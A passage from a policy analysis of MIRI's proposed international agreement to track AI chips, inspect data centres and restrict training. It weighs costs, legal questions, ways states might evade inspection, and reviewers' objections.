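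A secret project could train a banned model on a few thousand slow chips, using more electricity, so it would not need to match TSMC. Inspectors who concentrated on EUV machines would miss a factory that used only older machines. The agreement's definition of chipmaking equipment is broad enough to cover the older machines, but there are far more of them, and they make many products besides AI chips. The supply of adequate chips therefore depends much less on a few bottlenecks than the supply of the best chips does.

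China's membership therefore matters more than ASML's monopoly. If China joined and opened SMIC's factories to inspectors, they could count wafers there as they would in Taiwan. If it stayed out, other governments could slow its chip industry but not monitor it.

### Duties chipmakers already have

American chipmakers already have to investigate some of their customers. According to Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, a blog post that compares chip rules with those for other industries, the Trump administration imposed five duties in January 2026 as part of a policy of letting companies sell certain AI chips to China:

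- Chipmakers must check who their customers are, to the standard that banks use.
- They must show that those customers check their own customers in the same way.
- They must certify that customers have promised not to disclose the parameters of models trained on the chips without informing the US government.
- They must certify the physical security of their customers' customers, so that nobody can steal the chips.
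- They must send the chips to an outside laboratory, which confirms that they are no faster than reported.

The second and fourth duties already require a chipmaker to know something about what happens to its chips beyond the first buyer, which is a start on the custody record that Article VI would require. Independent testing would also help a treaty body, because the register depends on knowing each chip's speed. But a company can avoid the January rule's conditions by not making the sales they cover, while the duties under Article VI would apply to every new AI chip in every member country.

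The Chip Security Act would go further in tracking exports. Eight House members from both parties introduced it in May 2025 (Reuters, *U.S. lawmakers introduce bill to address AI chip smuggling*, 2025). As introduced, it would require chipmakers to add location-verification technology to chips before exporting them. The version that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March 2026 would instead let the Commerce Department choose among several methods, including location signals, on-site audits and company statements. The department would have up to a year after the bill became law to impose the requirement.

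Rehman points out two weaknesses in that version. The audits are "periodic", so they could fall on fixed dates, giving an owner time to move incriminating equipment. The deadlines are also longer than in the original bill, which Rehman suspects is the result of industry lobbying. The first weakness matters more for MIRI's purposes, since inspections of chip sites work best without warning.

The bill is also much less intrusive than MIRI's drafts. *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, notes that the draft bill excluded consumer hardware and barred any feature that could disable a chip without due process. MIRI's November agreement, by contrast, lists remote deactivation as a possible tool. The bill covers exports but not domestic sales, and it would not limit how many chips a company makes or how fast new chips can be.

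Congress was still deciding on the Chip Security Act in late 2026. By mid-October the House had passed its version of the annual defence bill and the Senate Armed Services Committee had approved another (Cooper and Burke, 2026, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*). In November senators were considering adding the Act or two other chip security bills to the defence bill, whose final text was expected in December.

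### The argument over whether tracking is feasible

The Semiconductor Industry Association, which represents Nvidia and other American chip companies, opposed the Chip Security Act in March 2026. It called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible", according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). The article summarises MIT Technology Review's November interview with Representative Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat and one of the bill's sponsors.

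Foster's account contradicts the association. He said that Nvidia representatives had worked with him on the technical questions and that their reaction was "yeah, of course we can do this." They put nothing in writing, Nvidia did not answer requests to confirm the story, and Foster has an interest in telling it. But the account is plausible, because the optional software that Nvidia announced in December 2025 could show which country a chip is in. Foster, a congressman and former particle physicist who has designed chips, had earlier told Reuters that Nvidia's chips already contained much of the necessary technology, and independent experts agreed.

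The CAIS Action Fund, an advocacy group that supports the bill, quotes Nvidia as calling software-based location checks "technically feasible to develop". It also objects to the trade associations' demand that the technology be "validated at a global deployment scale" before the law takes effect, since chipmakers would have to deploy the technology worldwide to test it. That is a good objection, but the industry's underlying worry is reasonable. A company can write software that reports a chip's location without knowing whether the software will withstand owners who try to deceive it. The bill allows a choice of methods, so Congress could start with audits and add location signals after a trial.

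Article VI depends less on this technology than the bill does. Between the factory and the data centre a chip is usually switched off and cannot report its location, so MIRI's scheme would rely on serial numbers, seals and people. But if the industry opposes a bill that occasional audits could satisfy, it would fight MIRI's limit on output much harder. Nvidia has the means to do so. CBS News' *Nvidia's "bulldog" lawyer ran $10 million lobbying push for chip sales* describes how the company's general counsel led a campaign to sell more chips to China and spoke to government officials several times a day.

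Foster plans to introduce a stricter bill in 2027 that would require a licence to operate an advanced GPU. The system would verify the licence before the chip could connect. MIRI mentions an international version among measures it left out of the November agreement. Under that version, manufacturers would build a lock into every new AI chip that let it work only while several governments approved. If a country left the agreement, the others could stop its chips by withholding approval. An American licensing system could help engineers develop such a lock, but China would not accept one that only Washington controlled.

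### Refusing sales to countries outside the agreement

Under Article VI, the treaty body would normally refuse any sale of AI chips or chipmaking equipment to a country that had not joined. Sales of other advanced chips (those made at 28 nanometres or better) would need authorisation and tracking. Neither draft specifies whether this rule covers finished products. If it does, companies would need permission to ship phones and many cars to non-members.

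Governments already restrict sales in this way, though less broadly. During the Cold War, Western countries coordinated controls on exports to the communist bloc, including semiconductors, and members of the Nuclear Suppliers Group now coordinate controls on nuclear exports. The United States limits chip sales to dozens of countries, but its policy has not been steady. In December 2025, senators from both parties proposed to halt licences for sales of the more powerful AI chips to China, Russia and other adversaries for at least 30 months (Bloomberg Government, *Senators Seek to Block Nvidia From Selling Top AI Chips to China*, 2025). A month later, the administration issued its conditions for selling some chips to China. Members of a treaty would have to keep refusing sales for decades, even to countries that offered a great deal of money.

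The MIRI Technical Governance Team argues that a coalition can succeed even if some countries stay out, though it accepts that universal membership would be safer. Critics of a ban often object that countries outside it would carry on. The team's answer is that if the United States, China and their close allies all joined, no outside country could make or buy state-of-the-art AI chips, and the chips outsiders already had would gradually break or become obsolete. Outsiders could still rent computing power from data centres in member countries, where inspectors would check how they used it, and the coalition could end that access if necessary.

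To attract members, the coalition would also let them use its computing clusters for permitted work, and richer countries would help poorer ones pay for monitoring. Members might ban AI services from countries that stayed out. Otherwise, companies in those countries could undercut competitors that had to pay for compliance, and those competitors would press their own governments to leave the coalition.

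This argument is convincing about the supply of new chips, since a country such as North Korea or Iran could not build a modern chip industry alone in any reasonable time. But about 18% of the capacity added worldwide since 2022 went to countries other than the United States and China, many of them American allies. That share of the 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025 is 3.6 million, and a banned training run needs only about 1,000. A country that already had a few large data centres could refuse to join and still have plenty of hardware for several years. The MIRI Technical Governance Team therefore considers it vital that every country with very large numbers of AI chips join, under economic pressure if necessary.

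Article VIII also weakens part of the argument, because existing chips would stop becoming obsolete if members no longer developed better ones. A non-member's H100s would stay competitive until they wore out, and its engineers would be trying to match chips that were no longer improving. The MIRI Technical Governance Team expects non-members to need many years of research to overcome a shortage of chips, which is probably right for small countries but less certain for a large, rich one.

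### What it would cost the industry

Scher and colleagues acknowledge that their agreement would impose costs on industry and financial markets and would give up the American lead in AI, but they do not estimate those costs. Astral Codex Ten discusses a different scheme, the AI Futures Project's Plan A, under which chip factories and their customers would register with the government and accept inspections. Its rough guess is that this would raise chip prices by a few per cent and make the chip industry one of the more heavily regulated in America. It compares the rules to those for prescription drugs such as Xanax, which is still cheap even though its makers and sellers must register and keep records.

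The comparison is fair for the tracking rules in Article VI, which are similar to Plan A's. Large companies already record serial numbers and shipments, and an added cost of a few per cent is small if, as the post says, the price of a given amount of computing falls by 30% each year. But that fall comes largely from better chips, so Article VIII would remove much of the saving that is supposed to offset the cost.

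Tracking would be a small part of the cost to the chip industry. The training ban would remove a large source of demand. AI companies could use their training chips to serve customers instead, and might then buy few new ones for some time even if the council set no limit on production. Shareholders would probably expect these losses as soon as governments began serious negotiations, and much of the financial damage could therefore come before the agreement took effect.

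Chipmakers would also dispute the premise. In defending its exports to China, Nvidia has argued that its commercial sales are no more of a security threat than sales of airliners or pickup trucks, according to the CAIS Action Fund. The comparison does not answer MIRI's concern, which is about what anyone might train on the chips. MIRI's reply to complaints about cost is that the risk of extinction outweighs them. For readers who accept this, the reply is enough to justify Article VI. It is less persuasive for the freeze on better chips, because it leaves open how much safety the freeze would add once inspectors are tracking every new chip.

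Governments can begin tracking chips before settling any of these questions. MIRI recommends that they start now, because chips that leave the factory without a record will be much harder to find later. At the present rate of growth, most of the AI computing capacity in use at the end of 2027 has not been built yet.

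## What the regime would require of cloud providers and data-centre owners

Most of the chips that inspectors tracked from the factory would go to a few American cloud companies, whose sites would become the treaty's main declared facilities. The companies could keep their buildings and chips and continue renting them out, but they would have to stop training frontier models and accept continuous inspection, partly by officials from a rival country. If existing models can already do much of the work of AI research, inspectors would also need to know what customers were using those models for, which the drafts barely address.

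### Who would run the declared facilities

Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71% of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. Google had about a quarter of the total, mostly in TPUs, the chips it designs itself.

Specialised clouds, often called neoclouds, mainly rent out AI chips. The largest, CoreWeave, held about 852,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, or roughly 4% of the world total, according to Epoch AI's *Methodology*. Epoch cannot assign about a quarter of all Nvidia capacity to a large company, and the dozens of other neoclouds may own most of it. Nobody has published a full list of them, so inspectors would need longer to find them than to find the hyperscalers.

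The spending figures are the companies' own forecasts. Those for Amazon and Microsoft come from Chittum (2026), *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card*; Alphabet's from Fitzgerald (2026), *Follow the CAPEX*; Meta's from Xinhua (2026), *Meta's Q3 revenue rises 26 pct, operating profit falls 37 pct*; and CoreWeave's from EconoTimes (2026), *CoreWeave Revenue Surges 168% as Net Interest Expense Drives $709 Million Loss*. The last column relies mainly on Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*.

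| Company | Planned capital spending, 2026 | Main uses of its AI chips |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | About $220 billion | Cloud customers, including Anthropic; its own models |
| Alphabet (Google) | $195–205 billion | Google DeepMind; search and advertising; cloud customers |
| Microsoft | About $170 billion | Cloud customers, including OpenAI; its own products |
| Meta | $135–145 billion | Its own AI lab; advertising and content feeds |
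| CoreWeave | $37–39 billion | Cloud customers, including OpenAI |

The four largest companies expect to spend a total of $720 billion to $740 billion, though some of this has nothing to do with AI, since Amazon also builds warehouses. All four have less spare cash than a year ago. Their combined free cash flow, the money left after running costs and capital spending, was $62 billion over the past twelve months, down 70% on the year before. Fitzgerald reports that Alphabet has also committed to $924 billion of future purchases. If the treaty's council limited chip production, Alphabet could have to pay for data centres that it couldn't fill with chips.

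### Article VII at one large site

Article VII, "Chip Use Verification", would require operators to accept "continuous on-site verification of total chip usage". Daily visits would not be enough, because a large data centre could complete a banned training run between them. For example, a data centre with 550 of Nvidia's 72-chip racks, all fitted with B300s, would have 39,600 chips, equivalent to about 100,000 H100s, and its computing equipment would draw around 89 megawatts. On MIRI's assumptions, it could finish a banned training run of 10^24 FLOP in 2.8 hours.

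The first method it lists is in-person inspectors. Keeping one on duty around the clock takes 168 hours of work a week, slightly more than four full-time jobs. If the United States and China each wanted someone present at all times, a site would need about ten inspectors, and 300 such sites would need 3,000. Scher and colleagues point to two American precedents. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission places two resident inspectors at each commercial nuclear plant, and meat companies may not slaughter animals unless government inspectors are on site. These are good precedents for the intrusion itself, but in both cases the inspectors work for the company's own government.

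Tamper-proof cameras would confirm that nobody moved chips or reconnected cables. The International Atomic Energy Agency uses more than 1,400 cameras worldwide to monitor nuclear material. If one camera could watch ten racks, this data centre would need 55 cameras. Twenty-six sites of the same size would need more than the agency has in its entire network.

The operator would also have to declare what its chips were doing. That is simple for Meta, which mostly runs its own programs, but a cloud company often rents out machines without knowing much about its customers' work. The company would have to make customers describe their work in enough detail for an inspector to check it, and cut off anyone who refused. Inspectors could check the declarations by rerunning some of the work. The draft on the If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies website would do this at the treaty body's facility, so customers'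 data and companies' models would have to leave the data centre. The November agreement drops that requirement and says only that the treaty body coordinates the reruns.

The treaty body's inspectors could also restrict the hardware by limiting the links between chips, capping the chips' speed or memory, or restricting the number formats they use. Slower links hamper training more than inference, but they would also hurt any customer whose model was too big for one rack. Scientific simulations often need 64-bit numbers, while AI mostly uses 16 bits or fewer, so a supercomputing centre might accept a block on the short formats and carry on with its normal work, but an AI company could not.

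Operators are supposed to keep AI chips apart from unrelated computers so that the chips are easier to monitor. But Scher and colleagues concede that this is not strictly necessary and that the inconvenience might outweigh the benefit. It probably would for Amazon, which told investors that customers who spend more on AI also use more of its ordinary computing, storage and networking. Amazon therefore has a commercial reason to keep its AI chips close to its other computers. The treaty body could reasonably apply this rule only to new buildings.

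If the treaty body decides that the available methods can't rule out prohibited work, the operator must switch the chips off, and inspectors must keep checking that they stay off. Article VII sets no notice period and no deadline for letting the site reopen. CoreWeave, which paid $846 million in net interest in the third quarter of 2026, or about $9 million a day, would still owe interest while its machines were idle. A hyperscaler could survive a few months of shutdown more easily than a company that borrows to buy chips. Under the November agreement, Washington could apparently veto the shutdown of an American site. That would protect the operator but weaken the provision that matters most when monitoring fails.

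### The business that would survive

Cloud companies could go on running existing models, which is already a large part of what they do. At the end of 2025 the five leading AI developers were using about 6.1 million H100-equivalents, by Epoch AI's estimates. That was around 31% of the roughly 20 million sold. If all five, like OpenAI, used about half of their capacity for research and training, then:

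6.1 million × 0.5 ÷ 20 million ≈ 15%

On this rough estimate, about a seventh of the world's AI computing capacity went to work that the agreement would mostly stop. The share is probably higher now, because OpenAI and Anthropic have been adding capacity faster than the world as a whole. Epoch AI thinks the top labs may take a much larger share within a few years.

Operators could offer the freed chips to other customers. According to Chittum, Microsoft's finance chief said in October 2026 that demand still exceeded supply. A company that lost its training customers might therefore fill the gap fairly quickly. Slower growth would hurt operators more. Amazon expects its cloud business to grow by more than 40% in both 2027 and 2028, and it would struggle to do so with a limit on new chips and no better models to sell.

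Some current services also depend on improvements that the agreement might forbid. Meta says its Muse models are expensive to run but expects to make them more than ten times as cost-efficient within a year, which would help make them profitable. Scher and colleagues want the research ban to cover better algorithms for inference as well as training. Unless the treaty body made an exception, Meta could still offer Muse but might have to keep running it at today's cost.

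Google and Meta use large AI models to choose which posts and advertisements people see, and each retraining of these models would count as a training run. Any large update to a model built before the agreement would also come under the stricter limit of 10^23 FLOP. Advertising brought in $63.1 billion of Meta's $64.6 billion revenue in the third quarter of 2026, according to Xinhua. The treaty body can exempt activities it considers safe, and negotiators would need to settle an exemption for these models before the United States signed.

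Approved training runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would continue, but at about $1 million or less each they would bring in little money.

Hosting chips from smaller owners would be a new business. If clusters below 1,000 H100-equivalents hold about 2% of the world's capacity, as the illustrative distribution used earlier implies, then about 1 million H100-equivalents would have to move at the end of 2026. That is slightly more than CoreWeave's fleet a year earlier. By Epoch AI's power figures, the chips would need between 0.9 gigawatts (if all were B300s) and 1.5 gigawatts (if all were H100s). CoreWeave added 0.26 gigawatts in its fastest quarter of 2025. Scher and colleagues accept that operators might have to build more space for relocated chips, but operators seem unlikely to be able to build this much within Article V's 120-day limit. Many small owners would probably have to store their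 chips, switched off and under seal, until space was available.

### Trade secrets and customers' data

Companies would have to reveal the most about training runs that needed approval. Besides the code and data, the treaty body could ask for copies of the model at any stage, including the finished version. The November agreement bars inspectors from taking data or storage devices out of the building, but it also requires governments to give the treaty body copies of models on request. Negotiators would have to decide whether officials could examine those copies only on site.

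The two drafts differ on who sees the information. Under the earlier one, the treaty body keeps the details of a declared run to itself unless it finds a violation, whereas the November agreement has it share information about declared runs with the American and Chinese governments so that each can check the other. An American company would have to assume that Chinese officials would learn how it trained any model in the monitored range. The 10^24 FLOP limit reduces the harm, because these would be small models trained with approved methods. But a company's customer records or medical data could be worth far more than the model.

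Scher and colleagues cite the START I treaty, under which the United States and the Soviet Union exchanged almost all the data that their missiles transmitted during test flights, along with any equipment needed to play it back. Rivals have therefore shared very sensitive technical information for verification. But a cloud company would be handing over other people's secrets, whereas the two governments agreed to share their own.

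Customers' privacy would depend on which monitoring methods the treaty body chose. A probe on a power cable measures current and reveals nothing a user typed. Re-running declared work is much more intrusive. If OpenAI's roughly one billion users each had one conversation a day and inspectors re-ran one in a thousand, a million private conversations a day would pass through the inspectors' computer. The computer could compare the results without any person reading them, but a hospital or law firm would want proof of that. Article VII's commentary says the methods should be secure and as narrow as possible. The treaty itself could go further by requiring inspectors to use physical measurements wherever these are good enough.

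### Military and intelligence sites

Article VII lets the treaty body use different methods at different sites, depending on how sensitive a site is and how likely it is to be used for AI. Under the November agreement, a secret site might have more automated monitoring and fewer areas open to foreign inspectors. Scher and colleagues expect that armed forces and intelligence agencies may not want any monitoring, and they present the lighter methods as a way to make the agreement acceptable to these organizations.

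The compromise is probably unavoidable, but it would make sensitive sites the most attractive places to cheat. A military data centre with 10,000 H100-equivalents could perform 10^24 FLOP in 28 hours. Neither draft limits how much computing capacity a government may classify as sensitive, so a government planning a secret project could reclassify a commercial site. Cloud companies that already sell to defence agencies might welcome reclassification, since it would keep foreign inspectors out of their buildings.

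Capping the total capacity under lighter monitoring would reduce the danger. The council could also require the same protection against training at every site and relax only the rules on who may enter. For example, a sealed device could measure the chips' current and report only whether it had detected training. Engineers have not yet shown that such a device could withstand tampering by a state, so for now the treaty would depend on intelligence agencies more at these sites than anywhere else. Scher and colleagues also warn that unequal rules could damage the agreement if members saw them as unfair.

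### What owners could claim in compensation

If the government took chips under the US Constitution's Fifth Amendment, as MIRI suggests, it would have to pay their owners "just compensation". Most operators would not lose their chips, however, and the amount they could claim would depend on exactly what the government had taken from them.

If the government bought chips outright, it would owe roughly their market price. At Epoch AI's estimated price for the B300, capacity costs around $17,000 per H100-equivalent. Buying out the American share of the small clusters, about 720,000 H100-equivalents, would cost some $12 billion. Buying all the AI chips in the United States at the end of 2026 would cost around $610 billion. Both figures are probably too high because older chips are worth less. On these estimates, Congress could easily afford to pay small owners, and regulating the hyperscalers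 would be much cheaper than buying them out.

The government can often regulate property without compensating its owner. Under the Supreme Court's test in *Penn Central* (1978), judges weigh the owner's financial loss, the owner's reasonable expectations and the nature of the government's action. Owners who can still use their property profitably usually lose. A cloud company that could still serve existing models would therefore have a weak claim for its lost training business, while one whose site stayed shut for years would have a stronger claim.

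Requiring data centres to admit resident inspectors could itself count as taking property. In *Cedar Point Nursery v. Hassid* (2021), the Supreme Court ruled that California had taken property by giving union organisers a right to enter farms. But it also said that the government may generally require access for inspections as a condition of a licence or permit. Congress could probably avoid most claims by licensing large data centres on condition that they allow inspections. Nobody has tested whether that would cover inspectors from a foreign government.

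Outside investors own part of some data centres, and lenders have accepted others as security for loans. Meta, for example, has agreed to pay 20% of the expected $41 billion cost of projects in Louisiana and Texas, and to rent the buildings from 2028 and 2029. If the treaty made the sites less valuable, the investors who own the other 80% would want compensation too. The treaty would leave all of this to national law, so a company's losses would depend heavily on where its data centres were.

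### Identifying customers and controlling remote access

If members decided to stop people in non-member countries from renting their chips, cloud providers would have to know who their customers were and where they were based.

American law has moved slowly towards such requirements. An executive order from January 2021 told the Commerce Department to make cloud companies verify the identity of their foreign customers. In January 2024 the department proposed a rule to do this. Under President Biden's 2023 order on AI, the rule would also have made the companies report foreign customers who trained large AI models that could help with cyberattacks. President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, before the department had finalised the rule. This removed the mandate for the training reports but left the 2021 order in place.

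US export controls restrict shipments of advanced chips to China, but Epoch AI noted that in early 2026 Chinese companies could still legally rent such chips in other countries. The Commerce Department did warn cloud companies in May 2025 that they might need a licence if they knew a Chinese customer would train models for weapons or military intelligence. The Remote Access Security Act, which the House of Representatives passed in January 2026 and sent to the Senate, would let the department control remote use of chips in the same way as exports.

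These measures would give a treaty body a useful start, because a provider that verifies its customers can pass the records to inspectors. But they cover only foreign customers, while MIRI's training limits would apply to everyone. An American start-up, for example, could rent 10,000 chips without being subject to these measures.

*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) proposes a larger role for cloud providers, as intermediaries between regulators and AI developers. Providers would secure the hardware, keep records, verify what customers were doing and cut off those who broke the rules. They could do much of this without reading customers' data. They could often tell training from inference and estimate the total computation using information they mostly collect already, such as how many chips a customer rents and how heavily it uses them. This remains a proposal,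 although banks already do similar work when they check customers for money laundering.

Having cloud providers check their customers' training runs works best when the provider has no stake in the result. CoreWeave could reasonably do this. But Google rents chips to other developers and also runs one of the leading AI labs. At the end of 2025, Google DeepMind was using about 1.6 million H100-equivalents, about a third as many as Google owned. Google could not be a credible judge of its own lab, and under MIRI's ban it would have a strong motive to cheat. Treaty inspectors could use providers' records to narrow their search, but they would still have to check the hyperscalers directly.

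### When existing models can do AI research

All these duties are based on the assumption that training is the main danger. In August 2025, Scher and colleagues judged that existing models did not obviously seem capable enough for their everyday use to contribute much to creating superintelligence, so inspectors could let data centres run them freely. According to the agreement's commentary, if a model could substantially automate AI development, governments would have to control inference too, which would require more invasive measures.

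That judgement is more than a year old and now looks less reliable. In November 2026, METR, an organisation that tests AI models, published a report titled *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*. Even in 2025, Scher and colleagues noted that some large technology companies said AI was writing a substantial fraction of their code. They also cited independent experts whose median forecasts for when AI research would be automated ranged from 2028 to 2033.

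A small team of skilled people could speed up prohibited research by choosing the ideas themselves and leaving much of the coding to today's models. That makes unrestricted inference a risk under a ban on research, even though the evidence above doesn't show that these models can run a research programme alone.

Suppose the operator of the 100,000-H100 site secretly gave 1% of it to models working on better training algorithms. The models would have 1,000 H100-equivalents, more than sixty times what anyone could keep unmonitored, and a current probe would correctly classify their work as inference. They would also need to test their ideas, and the whole site could complete about 850 training runs a day that were each just small enough to need no approval. The drafts count a large search over training settings as a single run, which would catch some of these tests, but experiments on unrelated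 ideas would apparently count separately. Inspectors would see many small, lawful training runs and have to work out what they were for.

Monitoring inference would therefore mean looking at content. AI companies already scan conversations for signs of attempts to make a biological weapon, though Scher and colleagues doubt that these checks are comprehensive. AI research would be harder to detect because it resembles ordinary programming and because the agreement allows research on specific applications such as medical diagnosis. If a service received a billion requests a day and a filter wrongly flagged one in a thousand, reviewers would face a million false alarms daily. A group could also split its research into innocent-looking pieces and send them from different accounts, so the provider would have to keep long records and link them to verified identities.

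Under present arrangements, a cloud company often couldn't monitor the requests its customers send to AI models. When a customer rents machines and runs its own copy of an open model, the provider doesn't see those requests. To monitor them, it would have to install software inside the customer's system or allow capable models to run only through services it could monitor. Customers would then lose much of the privacy that physical measurements were meant to protect.

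The treaty body might get better results by concentrating on the people most able to use the output. Article IX already suggests placing auditors in former AI research organisations. They could review how staff there used AI models, which would involve thousands of people instead of a billion. The treaty body could also restrict which models a declared facility may run. Inspectors could keep a list of approved models and check that nothing else was running, without reading any conversations. If the list left out models that were good at AI research, companies would have to withdraw their best products, but the list would be simpler to enforce than a filter on every request.

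Neither approach would cover open models run on small private clusters. Sixteen H100s have enough memory to hold the parameters of a leading open model, and no provider would be monitoring them. Such a cluster could run far fewer copies than a data centre, so monitoring the large sites would still reduce the total amount of automated research. But as open models improve, the same sixteen chips can do better work, even if nobody trains anything on them.

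## Reviewers' objections to the chip rules and the replies

Most reviewers of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* wrote about whether superintelligence would kill everyone and gave the chip rules a paragraph or less. Some objected that the rules are out of proportion to the evidence or too burdensome for governments to adopt. Others feared intrusive surveillance and concentrated power, or doubted that any treaty could stop the danger the book describes.

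Only two of the published reviews argue against the chip limit itself. *Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You*, in the American libertarian magazine Reason, treats it as part of an authoritarian programme. Clara Collier, in *More Was Possible*, a review for the magazine Asterisk, calls the chip monitoring draconian and says it follows from a very specific set of beliefs. Transformer's *Book Review* also calls the policies draconian, but finds them understandable given what Yudkowsky and Soares believe. Kraus (2025), in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, a review for the legal-affairs site Lawfare, mentions chip monitoring once, without arguing against it. Ball (2025), in *The end is nigh*, and *If Anyone Builds It Everyone Dies, a semi-outsider review* both attack the treaty that would enforce the limit, but do not mention the limit itself.

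These reviews help identify the premises people disagree about. They can't show how many people hold each view, because the few writers who chose to review a book about AI are not a representative sample of the public. The reviewers were also responding to the book's limit of eight GPUs, not to the sixteen-chip cap and verification plan in the November agreement.

### Are the rules out of proportion to the evidence?

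The reviewer in Reason argues that an extraordinary claim needs extraordinary evidence, and that Yudkowsky and Soares offer thought experiments instead. In the reviewer's view, banning research into a technology that already improves health and productivity would require much stronger evidence. Part of the argument is that language models only predict, and that ordinary, interpretable software does the planning in AI "agents". That part is out of date, since by late 2026 the models do most of that planning themselves. But the larger objection still holds, because a model's ability to act doesn't show that it would kill everyone.

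Collier is more precise about what the chip rules assume. In her account, Yudkowsky and Soares believe that the danger will come from a single superintelligent AI that other systems could not monitor or counter. They also believe this AI could improve its own code so much that the amount of hardware would hardly matter. If they are right, even a small cluster might be fatal, and a very low limit makes sense. If AIs could keep one another in check, or if an AI needed a lot of hardware to become dangerous, governments could allow larger clusters and would have more time to react.

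Max Harms, who works on alignment at MIRI, replied that the argument does not depend on a sudden leap in capability. In the book's scenario, the AI improves itself explosively only after it has taken control of the planet. Harms also saw no reason why several AIs could not advance in parallel. He considered the important point to be that a failure would be global and irreversible. He compared the situation to deflecting an asteroid, where engineers could draw on earlier space missions but would have only one attempt.

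In a comment on that reply, Collier said she would have agreed with a weaker claim, that building superintelligence carries an unacceptably high chance of killing everyone. She read the book as claiming that this outcome is inevitable. She thought the difference mattered for policy, because if the outcome is not certain, governments have to weigh risks against each other. Harms then agreed that the book does not prove the outcome is certain.

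A MIRI researcher and one of the book's sharper critics both accept that the danger is serious and that the book leaves it unproven, but they disagree about what that implies. Scher and colleagues think a 10% chance of extinction justifies a halt. They point out that the nuclear industry and many other fields take strict precautions against accidents that are hundreds of times less likely and would kill millions of times fewer people.

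That comparison justifies spending a great deal on safety, but it doesn't settle what to spend it on. Suppose the risk is 10%, cheaper measures would cut it to 6%, and a halt would cut it to 2%. The further reduction of four percentage points then has to justify the halt's extra cost. If cheaper measures would achieve almost nothing, as MIRI believes, the halt would account for nearly all of the eight-point reduction. So two people who agree that the risk is 10% could still reach opposite conclusions about the chip rules.

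The reviewer for Transformer complained that Yudkowsky and Soares do not spend nearly enough time explaining why other proposals are inadequate. A reader replied that the book has only 233 pages and that its online resources go further. The November agreement names some alternatives, including licensing AI developers, helping defenders first, and building advanced AI in a joint international project. Scher and colleagues reject these mainly on the grounds that nobody, including regulators, knows how to align advanced AI with human values.

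This is a good answer to a licensing scheme that would let companies build superintelligence with an official's approval, because the official would have no reliable test to apply, but it is a weaker answer to someone who wants many partial measures at once. Kraus thinks less drastic measures could be valuable, particularly if superintelligence turns out to be fairly easy to align and control, though nobody knows whether it will be.

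The proportionality objection is therefore strong against the book's certainty and much weaker against the case for caution. It also applies unevenly to the rules themselves. A register of large clusters is cheap and reversible, so a modest chance of catastrophe would justify it. A ban on training and research that might last for decades needs much better evidence that nothing milder would work. The cap is between the two. The If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies site concedes that something would be lost, but the loss falls on few people. (The separate complaint that sixteen chips is simply too low a number depends on where the training thresholds should be.)

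### What the rules would cost the economy

Collier wrote that MIRI's position means rejecting valuable work in favour of policies that "can't be implemented and would tank the global economy if they ...". She attributed this view to more mainstream AI safety organisations and gave no argument for either claim about the policies.

Harms asked how monitoring chips could do so much damage, when eight of them together cost more than $200,000 and few people own that many. Harms accepted that Nvidia's share price would fall, and probably those of other technology companies, but argued that these prices reflect profits investors expect in future, and that losing a future gain doesn't make people poorer than they are today. This is only partly right, because people who hold the shares in their pension funds would have less money to retire on and would probably spend less.

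Readers of Harms's reply tried to estimate the economic damage. One estimated that AI accounted for more than 10% of the value of the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, and perhaps 20% of US economic growth, and expected a large market crash and possibly a small recession. Another answered that governments often adopt policies that reduce growth by a fifth. A third took "tanking" to mean a fall of more than 10% in the index and thought the proposal would cause such a fall, but expected other serious plans for slowing AI to have similar effects.

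The growth figure probably understates the problem. If the US economy grows by 2% a year and AI investment provides a fifth of that, AI contributes 0.4 percentage points. But this counts only the yearly increase in investment. If companies stopped building data centres, the economy would lose all of that investment. The four largest cloud companies plan to spend a little over 2% of American GDP on capital projects in 2026, though not all of it on AI. Much of this spending pays for imported chips, so Taiwan and South Korea would share the loss. The agreement would also let owners replace worn-out chips, so some spending would continue. Even so, a sudden stop could cause a recession.

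Nearly all of this damage would come from banning large training runs and limiting chip production, rather than from the cap or the register. "Tank the global economy" is a large exaggeration if it refers to monitoring, as Harms interpreted it, but a reasonable warning about the full proposal.

### Whether governments could adopt them

A philosopher who reviewed the book on social media rejected its plan in one sentence. The philosopher thought a ban was extremely unlikely and could do harm if governments carried it out badly, since stopping the leading companies would give others time to catch up. A ban would also, in the philosopher's view, distract people from more concrete technical and policy work.

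MIRI's researchers agree that a partial halt is dangerous. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If the United States and China both stopped but did not enforce the halt elsewhere, they think the next competitor would probably need a couple of years to catch up. They therefore propose enforcing the halt worldwide. This answers the philosopher's worry about laggards but makes the plan harder to adopt, because a version covering only willing countries would achieve little.

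The evidence that the plan distracts people is mostly anecdotal. The philosopher described trying to persuade a wealthy person who took the risk of an AI takeover very seriously and could have doubled philanthropic spending on AI safety. The conversation failed because the donor thought "AI safety" meant stopping AI development, considered that a dumb idea, and was annoyed to hear about it. The philosopher guessed that Yudkowsky's TIME essay was a large part of the reason. One case is weak evidence about donors in general, but it suggests how demanding a ban could make it harder to win support for milder proposals. Supporters of a ban reply that the easier measures would not reduce the risk nearly enough, so losing some of them matters less.

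The disagreement about chips is narrower than it first looked. After criticism, the philosopher admitted that the remark about governing compute was poorly worded. The philosopher supports monitoring compute and thinks it would be extremely valuable for governments to be able to slow AI down later. MIRI also recommends building that ability before anyone decides to use it. A government could therefore start a chip register with support from both camps and leave the argument about a halt until later.

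Scher and colleagues seem to accept this order of events, since they describe their agreement as an end goal and include a plan for reaching it in stages. One supporter of a ban has argued that a government that had adopted all of Plan A, the AI Futures Project's scheme for controlling AI development, would need only two or three more steps to reach a full halt. A supporter of Plan A replied that people who dislike technology might even accept a halt more readily than Plan A, which involves automating much of the economy. This supporter worried more about how long a halt would last, because such agreements had often broken down in war games.

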